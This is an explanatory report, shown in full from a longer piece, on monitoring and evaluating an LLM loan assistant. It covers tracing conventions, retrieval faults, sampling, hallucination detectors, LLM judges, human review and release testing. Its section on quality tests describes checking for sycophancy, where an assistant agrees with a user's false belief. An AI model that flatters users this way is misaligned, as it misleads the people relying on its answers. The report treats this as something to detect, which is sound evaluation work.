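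The missing prompt version matters because much of a prompt is standing instructions that the developers wrote and sometimes change. These instructions made up 69% of all input tokens in Datadog's data. The bank can store each version of its instructions once and record the version number in a custom field on the span, which OpenTelemetry allows. *Mind the Metrics* lists prompt templates among the details that observability products already commonly log.

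### Why the names of the fields matter

A dashboard that adds up token use has to be set to read the field that holds the count. Groves points out that if an application reports the count under a different name, the dashboard shows zero and no error. Someone at the bank might think that nobody used the application that day.

Vendors invented their own field names in 2023 and early 2024, before OpenTelemetry had formed a group to agree on common ones. The first versions of OpenTelemetry's conventions barely covered tools, agents or retrieval. Groves considers version 1.37, from mid-2025, the first that developers could really use. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, version 1.40 added the retrieval span, and version 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning.

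The rules still have the status "Development", so names can change again. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository so that the group could work at its own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository had no official release on 21 August. Datadog's summaries of OpenTelemetry news up to October don't mention one either.

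To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry says libraries that adopted version 1.36 or earlier should keep sending the old names until a user switches on the new ones. Two applications can therefore both follow the rules but use different names.

Groves examined 13 libraries and products that send OpenTelemetry data and found large differences. Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own. Spring AI used the right names but sent numbers as text, so a product has to convert the token counts before adding them up. Even OpenTelemetry's own Python library sent an old version of the standard names by default. Groves's employer competes with some of these products, but anyone can check his findings by looking at the raw spans, which he recommends doing before trusting a claim of compatibility. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can also compare the fields with the official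 list.

The rival schemes are converging. Datadog (2026) reported in May that the OpenTelemetry collector could translate names from OpenInference, and from another early scheme called OpenLLMetry, into the official ones. In June the company behind OpenInference donated it to OpenTelemetry, according to a post on the Dynatrace Community site.

In a Dimensional Research survey sponsored by Elastic, 11% of companies had OpenTelemetry in production, up from 6% a year earlier, and another 36% were experimenting with it. These figures cover OpenTelemetry for any kind of software, so the share using it for LLM calls was probably lower. The share with LLM observability could still have been higher than these figures, because a company can send traces to a vendor in the vendor's own format. Counting OpenTelemetry users to check Gartner's forecast would miss those companies.

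### A refusal based on an old rule

On 1 March the bank lowers the minimum income for a small loan from €2,000 a month to €1,600. In April a woman who earns €1,750 a month applies. The bank's search index contains both the old rule and the new one, and the search ranks the old one higher. The LLM application puts only the top result into the prompt. The assistant recommends refusing the loan and writes that her income is below the required €2,000.

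With the optional fields switched on, the trace looks like this:

| Span | Time | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 4.1 seconds | Recommendation: refuse; no error |
| Retrieval | 0.2 seconds | Query: "minimum income small loan"; results: income-rule-2024 (score 0.91), income-rule-2026 (score 0.88) |
| Tool call: fetch income | 0.3 seconds | €1,750 a month; no error |
| Model call | 3.5 seconds | Model and version; prompt version 12; 3,200 tokens read, 240 written; prompt and output; no error |

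The fault appears in the retrieval span, where the top result is a rule that expired in March. The model call looks normal. The prompt contains a minimum of €2,000 and the correct income of €1,750, which leads to a refusal, and the document the model received fully supports the drafted reasons. The bank should remove the old rule from the index or make the search exclude expired documents. Rewriting the prompt or changing the model would probably not help.

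In their review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) at Monash and Deakin universities insist on judging retrieval separately from the model's answer. Otherwise, they explain, nobody can tell whether a poor answer came from missing documents, irrelevant ones or the model's poor use of good ones. Scoring an answer and explaining it both depend on a record of what the application did.

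OpenTelemetry's default settings would have hidden the fault, because the retrieval span would have shown a quick search without errors and left out the documents. Switching on the document field helps here only because the bank puts the year in its identifiers. OpenTelemetry specifies an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but not a date or version. If the bank had kept the rule under the plain name "income-rule" and overwritten it in March, an engineer could not tell from the identifier which text the search had returned.

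The trace also helps the bank find other applicants who were wrongly refused. An engineer can search for every refusal since 1 March in which the old rule was the top result and the applicant earned at least €1,600 but less than €2,000. Suppose there are 200 such refusals a month.

### Recording every request or a sample

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. In Dimensional Research's survey, 31% of respondents sampled data for this reason.

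If the bank kept a random 1%, it would have 1,000 traces a month, enough to estimate its typical response time. But it would expect to keep only about two of the 200 wrongful refusals, and there is a 13% chance (0.99 to the power of 200) that it would keep none. Even if an engineer spotted the fault in one of the two, the bank could not use its traces to identify the 198 or so people whose refusals it had not kept.

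Choosing traces more carefully helps only partly. The application can decide whether to keep a trace at the start of a request, but little information is available then beyond the model and server it is about to call. Tail sampling makes the decision once the trace is complete. A common approach is to keep every trace that was slow or returned an error, but the April refusal was not slow and returned no error. Keeping all refusals would capture it, but would miss the wrongful acceptances an outdated rule would produce if the bank raised its minimum income.

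Recording everything is the sensible choice for this bank. Its 100,000 requests a month average just over two a minute and, at four spans each, produce 400,000 spans. The choice would be harder for a consumer chatbot with millions of conversations a day, partly because of storage costs.

### Personal data and how long to keep it

The fields that show what went wrong are also the most sensitive. A loan prompt, for example, contains a person's income and perhaps their debts. OpenTelemetry therefore tells libraries to leave out instructions, prompts and outputs unless the company running the application opts in. The company can then put the text on the spans, which suits testing or a system whose storage meets privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it on the span. The bank's operations staff could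 then look into slow requests without being able to read anyone's finances.

Libraries can also let the company supply a function that edits the text before it is stored. OpenTelemetry advises running this function for every request, even if the request's trace is not in the sample. A company could therefore sample its traces and still keep every prompt and answer.

Editing can remove too much or too little. If the bank deletes every number, it removes account numbers but also the €1,750 and €2,000 that an engineer needs to understand the refusal. It would be better to replace the applicant's name and account number with a code and keep the income. A bank that cleans only its prompts may leave personal details in a search query or in the data that a tool returned. Wang describes a TrueFoundry setting that removes inputs and outputs from exported traces, but advises customers to check the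 remaining fields themselves.

Some analysis can be done without collecting the text of prompts. Datadog estimated how many tokens of each prompt were standing instructions by counting characters and dividing by four, to avoid collecting its customers' sensitive data.

OpenTelemetry does not set a retention period. Wang recommends that companies decide how long to keep content, and who may read it, before they start recording it. If the bank deleted its traces after 30 days, it could not examine them when the complaint arrived in June. The law may also require it to keep some records longer and delete others sooner.

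The parts of a record can also expire at different times. A span may refer to a prompt the bank has deleted, or to income-rule-2024 when nobody has kept a copy of that rule. The bank should keep old rules and old versions of its instructions for at least as long as the traces that refer to them.

### Agents and faults between calls

The loan assistant follows the same steps every time, but an agent with more freedom chooses its own, and each step can succeed even when the sequence is wrong. If the bank let an agent decide when to request a credit report, the agent might request one for an applicant who earns €900 before checking the minimum income. It would correctly recommend refusal, and no span would show an error, but the credit check would have been unnecessary and might have left a mark on the applicant's credit record. An engineer could notice this only by reading the spans in order.

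Naveed and colleagues list other faults that a correct-looking final answer can hide, including loops, invalid tool inputs and tasks the agent only partly completed. They recommend monitoring the steps the agent took as well as its result.

Recording the whole path is harder than recording model calls. Many companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a server that can log the model, tokens and time taken without changes to each application. But Wang notes that a gateway cannot record planning, searches or tools that run inside the application, so developers have to instrument those separately. Even a complete trace leaves out any reasoning that the model's supplier does not release.

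Long sequences of calls were still uncommon in early 2026. In Datadog's data, 59% of requests to agent applications involved only one service call, and 18% involved three or more. If agents take on longer tasks, faults between calls will probably cause a larger share of failures.

### How often model calls fail

Datadog also found that 5% of model calls returned an error in February 2026, and that 60% of those errors came from rate limits. Rate limits are caps that suppliers place on how much a customer can send in a given time. In March, 2% of calls failed, and rate limits caused almost a third of those failures. There were nearly 8.4 million rate-limit errors that month, which implies that the data covered more than a billion calls.

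Rate-limit errors thus fell from 3% of all calls to about 0.6%, while other errors fell from 2% to about 1.4%. Datadog does not explain the drop. The overall error rate changed so much in a month that neither 5% nor 2% is a safe planning figure. At those rates, the bank would have 2,000 to 5,000 failed model calls a month if it made one call per request.

Most of its applicants might never notice the errors. Datadog counts calls, so an application that fails twice and succeeds on the third attempt adds two errors to the total even though the user gets an answer. When many applications retry at once, they can also add to the load that triggered the limit. Datadog recommends waiting before a retry, having a second model available, and capping the number of calls an agent can make.

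These error rates leave out wrong answers such as the April refusal. Datadog acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more than companies in general and tend to take software performance seriously. All of them were sending LLM traces to an observability product, so the study cannot show how the unobserved deployments in Gartner's forecast perform.

### What current tools lack

An application can have good records of each component and still lack a record of the whole system. Sisodia found that no existing system connects signals from the model with signals from the hardware. If a model reports low confidence in an answer, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the question was hard or the graphics chip was short of memory. This finding comes from one engineer's reading of five papers, but Naveed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 94 sources, 37 of them academic and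 57 unreviewed, including blogs and product documents. None of the 94 covered an entire production system from incoming data to business results.

Naveed and colleagues also point to recent studies of developers, which argue that observability should link prompts, answers and intermediate steps to what happened in the application as a result. The bank would want to connect each trace with any later complaint and, if it made the loan, with whether the customer repaid it. That information is usually stored in other systems and may arrive months after the trace.

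*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, covered 136 works. It found that automated and customizable monitoring was scarce, and that tools for tracking accuracy and drift were better than those for matters such as fairness. The 2026 review describes detection and alerts as largely automated, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating and fixing problems. The two reviews selected their sources differently, so the contrast may not reflect a year of progress. The remaining manual work suggests that a company buying observability software should budget for staff to use it.

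There is little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other unreviewed sources. A bank choosing a product would do well to run its own trial, for example by putting an expired rule into a test copy of its search index and measuring how long its engineers take to find it.

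## Scoring the quality of answers

The bank's traces contain everything its loan assistant wrote in April, but they don't mark which answers were wrong. The bank has no list of correct answers either, because staff would have to decide all 100,000 requests a month themselves to make one. It can instead compare each answer with a rule, the applicant's reaction, the retrieved documents, the model's other attempts at the same question, or the opinion of a second model or a person. These checks are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The bank can run the cheapest ones on every answer, but people will read only a small share.

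### Fixed rules and user feedback

A fixed rule is a short program that looks for one fault. For the loan assistant, one rule could check that every euro amount in the answer also appears in the application or the retrieved documents, and another could check that any comparison between two amounts is correct. If the assistant refused someone because her €1,750 was "below the minimum of €1,600", the second rule would catch it. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a similar method from FlowX. The program looks for exact or near matches between values in the answer and the source, tests whether related figures add up, and combines the results into one score. FlowX's product also uses an LLM judge alongside these rules.

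Rules miss any fault that nobody thought to write a rule for. The April refusal would pass, because both €1,750 and the outdated €2,000 were in the prompt and the first is smaller. Rules also raise false alarms, for example when the assistant correctly converts €1,750 a month into €21,000 a year, a number that appears in none of the documents.

User feedback can reveal faults that no rule covers. The bank could put a rating button under each answer, and track complaints and how often staff overrule the assistant. But applicants can only report what they notice. Most people refused under the old rule may never learn that the minimum had fallen, and applicants the assistant wrongly accepts have little reason to complain. Users may also give high ratings to an assistant that agrees with them.

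The most reliable feedback can take months to arrive. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents for insurance whose developers learn of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Loan repayments take similarly long to reveal mistakes, and the bank would never find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

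### Checking each claim against the documents

To score groundedness, software splits the answer into claims, finds the passage in the source documents most relevant to each claim, and has a model decide whether the passage supports it. If a refusal letter makes four claims and the documents support all but one, such as a missed payment that the assistant invented, the letter scores 0.75.

This catches made-up details, but the April refusal would still get a perfect score even though it was based on an expired rule. So would a letter that quoted a rule accurately but left out an exception in the sentence that follows it in the source.

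Researchers usually report a detector's performance as AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model trained to attach realistic probabilities to its decisions, on six sets of claims and answers paired with source documents. Jev's median AUROC was 0.823, and it scored 0.755 on the hardest set. On RAGTruth, a public collection of answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages, replacing a general question with one written for the task raised the score from 0.788 to 0.880.

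Jev made some errors that a bank should expect in long conversations. In one case, the model's final reply mentioned a false detail only to withdraw it, but Jev still estimated a 61% to 78% probability of hallucination.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested its detector on a set of answers, 34.9% of which people had found to contain hallucinations. Among the answers the detector flagged, the figure was 80.8%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. The detector also missed 203 answers with hallucinations. These results come from a single benchmark, and the share of flags that are false alarms would be much higher in a system that hallucinates less often, as the arithmetic below shows.

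### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach needs no documents. A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time, so disagreement among its answers is a warning sign. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of how much the meaning varies, ignoring differences in wording. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

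semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

Suppose the bank asks its assistant for the minimum income ten times. If the assistant answers €1,600 seven times and €2,000 three times, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. If each has a different meaning, it is 2.3.

The method can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If the search always returns the expired rule, all ten answers will give €2,000 and the score will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary errors and so tend to change from one attempt to the next. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for errors that persist when someone rephrases the question, and finds these harder to detect from a model's uncertainty.

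When models are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer on every attempt. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the method at the bank BNY on seven datasets, including financial summaries and handwritten cheques. Depending on the dataset, every attempt had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. Semantic entropy is zero in those cases. With GPT-5.4, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62, so on some datasets it did no better than guessing.

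Pawar and colleagues also used the probabilities that the model assigned to the words in its repeated answers. Their TopK score combines average token uncertainty with the variation in confidence between attempts. On GPT-5.4 it beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81. It still misses errors that a model repeats confidently, and the datasets had only 30 to 200 examples each, so small differences between methods mean little.

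A broader comparison gives similar results. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models for five of the detectors.

| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
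| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that it is right | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | Contradictions between repeated answers | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the words in one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning between repeated answers | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| MIND | The model's internal activity while it writes | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 |

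Asking a model how sure it is works poorly as a test. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did better than semantic entropy in each of these three kinds of task. Generating ten answers for semantic entropy costs about ten times as much as generating one, and can cost more than having an LLM judge read the answer once. MIND was often the best, but it uses the model's internal activity, which a company renting a closed model normally cannot see.

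Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide which answers were hallucinations, so their figures partly measure agreement with an LLM judge. Small open models may also behave differently from the models a bank would buy, but the BNY test on GPT-5.4 gives no reason to expect semantic entropy to do better on those.

### Using a second model as a judge

An LLM judge receives the question, the answer, any documents and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. Its main advantage over other automatic methods is that the instructions can cover almost anything a person could check by reading, including tone, completeness and whether the reasons support the recommendation. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, published studies typically find a correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 between LLM judges' scores and people's, compared with 0.40 to 0.60 for software that measures similarity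 to a reference answer.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked two inexpensive models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge machine-written summaries of news articles. Each model had to explain its judgment and quote the first unsupported passage it found. The models' judgments matched the existing human labels on 86% to 89% of the summaries.

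High overall agreement can hide a judge that misses most errors. In the larger of the two datasets, only 18.4% of the 1,600 summaries contained a hallucination, so a judge that passed every summary would have been right 81.6% of the time. A company should therefore ask how accurate the judge is on good and bad answers separately.

Two of the researchers then re-examined 141 summaries on which the models and the old labels did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the old label, the researchers sided with the models in 70 of 84 cases, so some of the models' apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. But the researchers could read the models' reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them.

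The two judges also made different mistakes. Among the re-examined summaries, GPT-5 Mini alone rated 19 as sound, and the researchers agreed with it on one. Gemini alone flagged 31, and the researchers agreed with 26 of those flags. If a company switched from one judge to the other, its reported hallucination rate could jump even though its answers had not changed.

A judge's scores can also depend on an answer's length and style, regardless of whether the answer is correct. When comparing two answers, a judge may pick the first one because of its position, which the bank can detect by running the comparison again in the opposite order. To test the effect of length, the bank could add harmless sentences to a sample of correct answers and see whether the scores rise.

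### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose a judge flags 8% of the loan assistant's answers as wrong. The true error rate could be higher or lower, depending on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags. Specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. The flagged answers consist of wrong answers that the judge caught and correct answers that it flagged by mistake:

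flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75%. For a month of 100,000 answers, that works out as follows:

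| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3,188 | 562 | 3,750 |
| Correct answers | 4,812 | 91,438 | 96,250 |
| All answers | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |

About 60% of the judge's flags are false alarms, even though it accepts about 95% of correct answers, because the remaining 5% outnumber the errors. Likewise, if only 3.75% of answers were wrong, the detector whose flags were right 80.8% of the time would be right on about 23% of them, assuming its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

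The formula is an old one from medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count correct answers where the bank counts errors, so their sensitivity is the bank's specificity and vice versa. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a company has people label a set of answers, called a calibration set, and compares their labels with the judge's.

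The estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 8% flagged, a specificity of 0.93 would put the true error rate at 1.3%, and 0.97 would put it at 6.1%. To estimate the bank's specificity to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 456 correct answers. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the answers being scored.

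Weak judges make this much worse, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 0.80 for the bank's judge and zero for a judge that flags answers at random. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured values from 0.09 to 0.67 for two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on exam questions in mathematics and biology.

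Fiedler also found that a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A bank that replaces its assistant's model should therefore label a new calibration set before trusting the corrected rate. If it reuses the old set to compare the two models, the correction can make the better model look worse.

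### What human review adds

People can apply knowledge that is in neither the prompt nor the retrieved documents. A loan officer who remembers the March change would spot the April refusal at once. Reviewers need written criteria to score answers consistently, and two people should independently score at least some of the answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that reviewers often agree more when they choose the better of two answers than when they grade each one. But choosing between two answers doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so it is less useful for estimating an error rate.

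Reviewers make mistakes too. The two researchers who re-examined the disputed news summaries agreed on 88% of them in one dataset and 83% in the other. These were hard cases, so agreement should be higher on ordinary answers. Still, a company that treats a single reviewer's verdict as the truth will count some of the reviewer's errors as the judge's. Hiding the judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided would help keep the two verdicts independent.

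Which answers people read matters as much as how many they read. If the bank's staff read only the 8,000 flagged answers, they will learn how many flags are false alarms but not how many errors the judge missed, because those 562 errors are among the 92,000 answers that the judge passed.

If the only goal is to estimate the error rate, human review can be more precise than a corrected judge. Suppose staff label 500 answers drawn at random from the month in the table. If they just count the errors, they will get about 3.75%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 percentage points. If they instead use those labels to calibrate the judge and correct its count for the whole month, the margin grows to about 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and human labels alone were more precise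 for all seven. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better.

The bank can also combine the human sample with the judge's results using PPI++, a method Fiedler found more stable than the correction formula. PPI++ starts from the error rate in the human sample, then adjusts it if the judge flags a larger or smaller share of answers over the whole month than in the sample. This would cut the bank's margin of error to about 1.4 points.

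With the correction formula, the bank can reuse its old calibration set if the assistant's error rate changes next month but the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. The other two methods need new labels. A judge can also flag individual answers for someone to review before they reach a customer, which a sample of 500 cannot do.

### Accuracy, logic, citations, bias and sycophancy

Gartner's release does not specify how to measure the qualities it wants companies to check. They need different tests, and no single "quality score" can stand in for all of them. For the loan assistant, the tests could look like this:

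| Quality | Test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Compare the minimum income in the answer with the rule now in force | Someone has to keep a trusted source up to date |
| Logical correctness | Recalculate whether the applicant's income meets the minimum; have a judge read the rest of the argument | Most reasoning isn't a calculation |
| Citation accuracy | Look up the cited document, then check that the cited passage supports the sentence | A true statement can have the wrong citation |
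| Bias | Submit the same application again with only the applicant's name changed, and compare refusal rates between groups | A single answer shows almost nothing |
| Sycophancy | Ask the same question neutrally and with a false belief attached, such as "I know the minimum is €1,500" | A change of answer is reasonable if the user supplied new facts |

For factual accuracy, the comparison has to use a source other than the passage that the assistant retrieved. Otherwise it only measures groundedness again.

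A program can do the first part of the citation test by looking up the document's identifier. The second part is the claim check described above, limited to the passage the answer cites. Gartner's Prasad recommends that people validate citation accuracy, which makes sense for important answers because automatic claim checks still make many mistakes.

Bias and sycophancy are harder to find in stored traces because they show up as a difference between two answers. A refusal may look reasonable until someone sees that the assistant accepted the same application under another name. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* describes the general technique of metamorphic testing, in which testers change something that should make no difference and check whether the output changes, which works even when nobody knows the right answer.

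One changed decision doesn't prove bias, because the model's output may vary by chance. The bank would need to run each version several times, over many applications. Even then, changing names would not reveal every form of bias. The assistant might treat all names alike but count a gap in employment against applicants, which could affect more women than men. To find this kind of bias, the bank has to compare outcomes between groups in its real decisions.

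A sycophancy test can also include a challenge to the model's answer. If the assistant correctly gives the minimum as €1,600 and the user replies "Are you sure? I read that it was €1,500", the assistant should keep its answer unless the user offers evidence. User ratings would be a poor way to score this, since users may well be happier when the assistant agrees with them.

### How teams evaluate agents in use

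Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of what companies do. Between July and October 2025, they surveyed people who build agents and received 306 responses, 86 of which concerned agents in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams with such agents.

Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people with deployed agents answered the one about evaluation methods. Of these, 23 used human checks, 16 used an LLM judge, 13 used fixed rules and 12 compared outputs with a knowledge base or reference data. Twelve used both human checks and a judge. Respondents could choose several methods, so 23 of 31, or 74%, is the share that used human checks at all, although Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

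"Human checks" include domain experts testing an agent during development and users reviewing its output before acting on it. More than nine in ten of the deployed agents served people, and about half served the company's own employees, who can often recognize a bad answer. For example, one agent suggests repairs to computer systems, and engineers decide which to carry out. This kind of review may prevent errors from doing harm without producing a score the company could count later.

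Seven of the 20 interviewed teams had an LLM judge scoring answers while the agent was in use, and all seven also used human reviewers. Typically, the judge gives every final answer a confidence score. Answers above a set threshold go out automatically, and the rest go to an expert. Experts also read a random share of the answers that passed, for example 5%.

This is a sensible design because the random share lets a team find errors that the judge missed. For the bank, 5% of the 92,000 passed answers would be 4,600 answers, containing about 28 of the 562 missed errors. That is enough to notice a recurring problem such as the expired rule, but the other 534 errors would still go out.

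The sample probably overrepresents teams that take evaluation seriously. Pan and colleagues found interviewees through their own professional contacts and advertised the survey at events for agent developers, many of them connected with the University of California, Berkeley. They warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Still, their interviews make it doubtful that most companies could calibrate a judge well today. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known correct answers. One team that built a set spent months on the first 40 or so examples and another six months reaching about 100. If the bank measured its judge's 95% specificity on only 100 correct answers, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, more than the entire error rate it wants to estimate.

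## Testing changes before release and detecting drift afterwards

The bank's developers rewrite the loan assistant's instructions to make its refusal letters friendlier. Testing both versions on the same requests before release is fairer than releasing the new one in May and comparing its scores with April's, because the May applicants may have easier cases. The bank therefore needs a test set, a fixed collection of requests with an agreed standard for a good answer to each.

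### Building a test set from past traces

Traces contain real requests, so an engineer can turn the April refusal into a test case. The test uses the applicant's income of €1,750 and a search index with both income rules, and it passes if the assistant applies the €1,600 minimum.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases from real failures. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on each case, and a sample answer that passes proves the case is solvable. The set should also cover opposite mistakes, because if the bank collected only wrongful refusals, an assistant that accepted everyone would get a perfect score.

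A test set of past failures is unusually hard, so the bank should add ordinary requests. Even then, a score of 92% on the test set doesn't mean that 92% of real applicants get a good answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run at every change. It also advises keeping some cases away from the developers, because a prompt can fit the known cases and still fail on new ones. Someone also has to keep the expected answers up to date, since every case that expected a €2,000 minimum became wrong on 1 March.

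### Release gates

A release gate runs the test set automatically and blocks a version that performs too badly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. If the bank had also run it for the new income rule, with a test applicant earning €1,750, its developers could have seen the wrong refusal in March. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* adds scheduled runs and has the team responsible for each production incident write a permanent test for it.

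*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working release gate for a marketing assistant. The gate measures five things, including the share of tasks completed (at least 80%), safety tests passed (at least 95%) and researched answers that cite evidence (at least 80%). It releases versions that meet all five thresholds and rejects any that fall below 70% of a threshold. People decide on the rest. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the test set grew from 59 to 133 cases and the gate rejected two versions. It would have released both without the evidence measure.

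Fixed thresholds like these catch broken versions but miss smaller declines. The marketing assistant normally completed 92% to 95% of its tasks, so it could have dropped to 81% and still passed. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) compares each new version with the previous one instead. Its gate stopped deliberately worsened prompts on two sets of support tickets, even when the share of answers that followed company policy fell by only two percentage points. But a gate this strict may also stop harmless changes, because scores vary by chance.

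### A drop from 92% to 89%

The bank runs both versions of its assistant on 400 cases. The old version passes 368 (92%) and the new one 356 (89%).

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 342 | 26 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 18 |

McNemar's test uses only the 40 cases where the result changed. If the two versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to get better as to get worse, and the bank would expect about 20 of each. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

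(26 − 14)² / (26 + 14) = 144 / 40 = 3.6.

Chance alone would produce a value this high about 6% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.06. If the bank had treated the two scores as coming from different sets of cases, the p-value would have been 0.15.

The bank has not shown that the new version is worse at the usual 5% cutoff. It also hasn't shown that the two versions are equally good, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a drop of 6.1. The p-value of 0.06 doesn't mean there is a 94% probability that the new version is worse.

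*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for a decline. On the same 40 cases it gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the new version would fail. A one-sided test makes sense for a gate meant only to stop declines, but the bank has to choose the test before it sees the results. Here the bank should hold the release under either test, because friendlier letters are not worth a probable drop in accuracy and someone can read the 26 worsened cases in an afternoon.

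Those 26 cases may have something in common. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an argument by Ma and colleagues that teams should track groups of similar cases, because an overall score can hide a problem in one group. Suppose nine of the 26 concern self-employed applicants and none of the 14 improvements do. The probability of all nine changes going the same way by chance is 0.4%, which is convincing even if the bank checked ten groups.

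### How many cases a firm verdict needs

The number of cases depends on the size of the drop, *d*, and on the share of cases whose result changes, *f*. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, the formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, comes to

N = 7.85 × (*f* − *d*²) / *d*².

| Real drop | Cases needed if 10% of results change | Cases needed if 20% change |
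|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 3 points | 865 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |

The bank would need about 865 cases to detect a 3-point drop. With 400, it would miss a real drop of that size about half the time.

Adding 465 cases and repeating the same test would raise the risk of a false alarm, because each test can produce one by chance. Kotawala describes a stricter threshold that stays valid however often someone checks the results, but on one large benchmark it required 2.15 times as many cases. Running 865 new cases and testing once would be simpler.

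The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. In one of Kotawala's comparisons of two models on exam questions, adjusting for the similarity of questions within a subject raised the required number from 432 to 13,621. If the bank made its 400 cases by changing the names in 40 traces, they would provide little more evidence than 40 cases.

### Running each case more than once

Some test results change even when the assistant stays the same. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model twice on about 25,000 questions, with settings meant to remove randomness, and 1.3% of the scores changed. When they used different hardware or serving software, up to 2.8% changed. At those rates, 5 to 11 of the bank's 400 cases would change.

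An LLM judge adds more variation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge that scored the same 82 items twice gave the same verdict on 71 of them. At that rate, 54 of 400 verdicts would change even if every answer stayed the same. These changes should go in both directions about equally, so they don't make a version look worse on average. But they raise *f*, which increases the number of cases needed.

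The bank can reduce this noise by running each case, say, five times and comparing the share of runs that pass. It still has 400 cases, not 2,000, because repeated runs add no new kinds of applicants. Repeats also reveal unreliable behavior. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### Plausible changes that lowered quality

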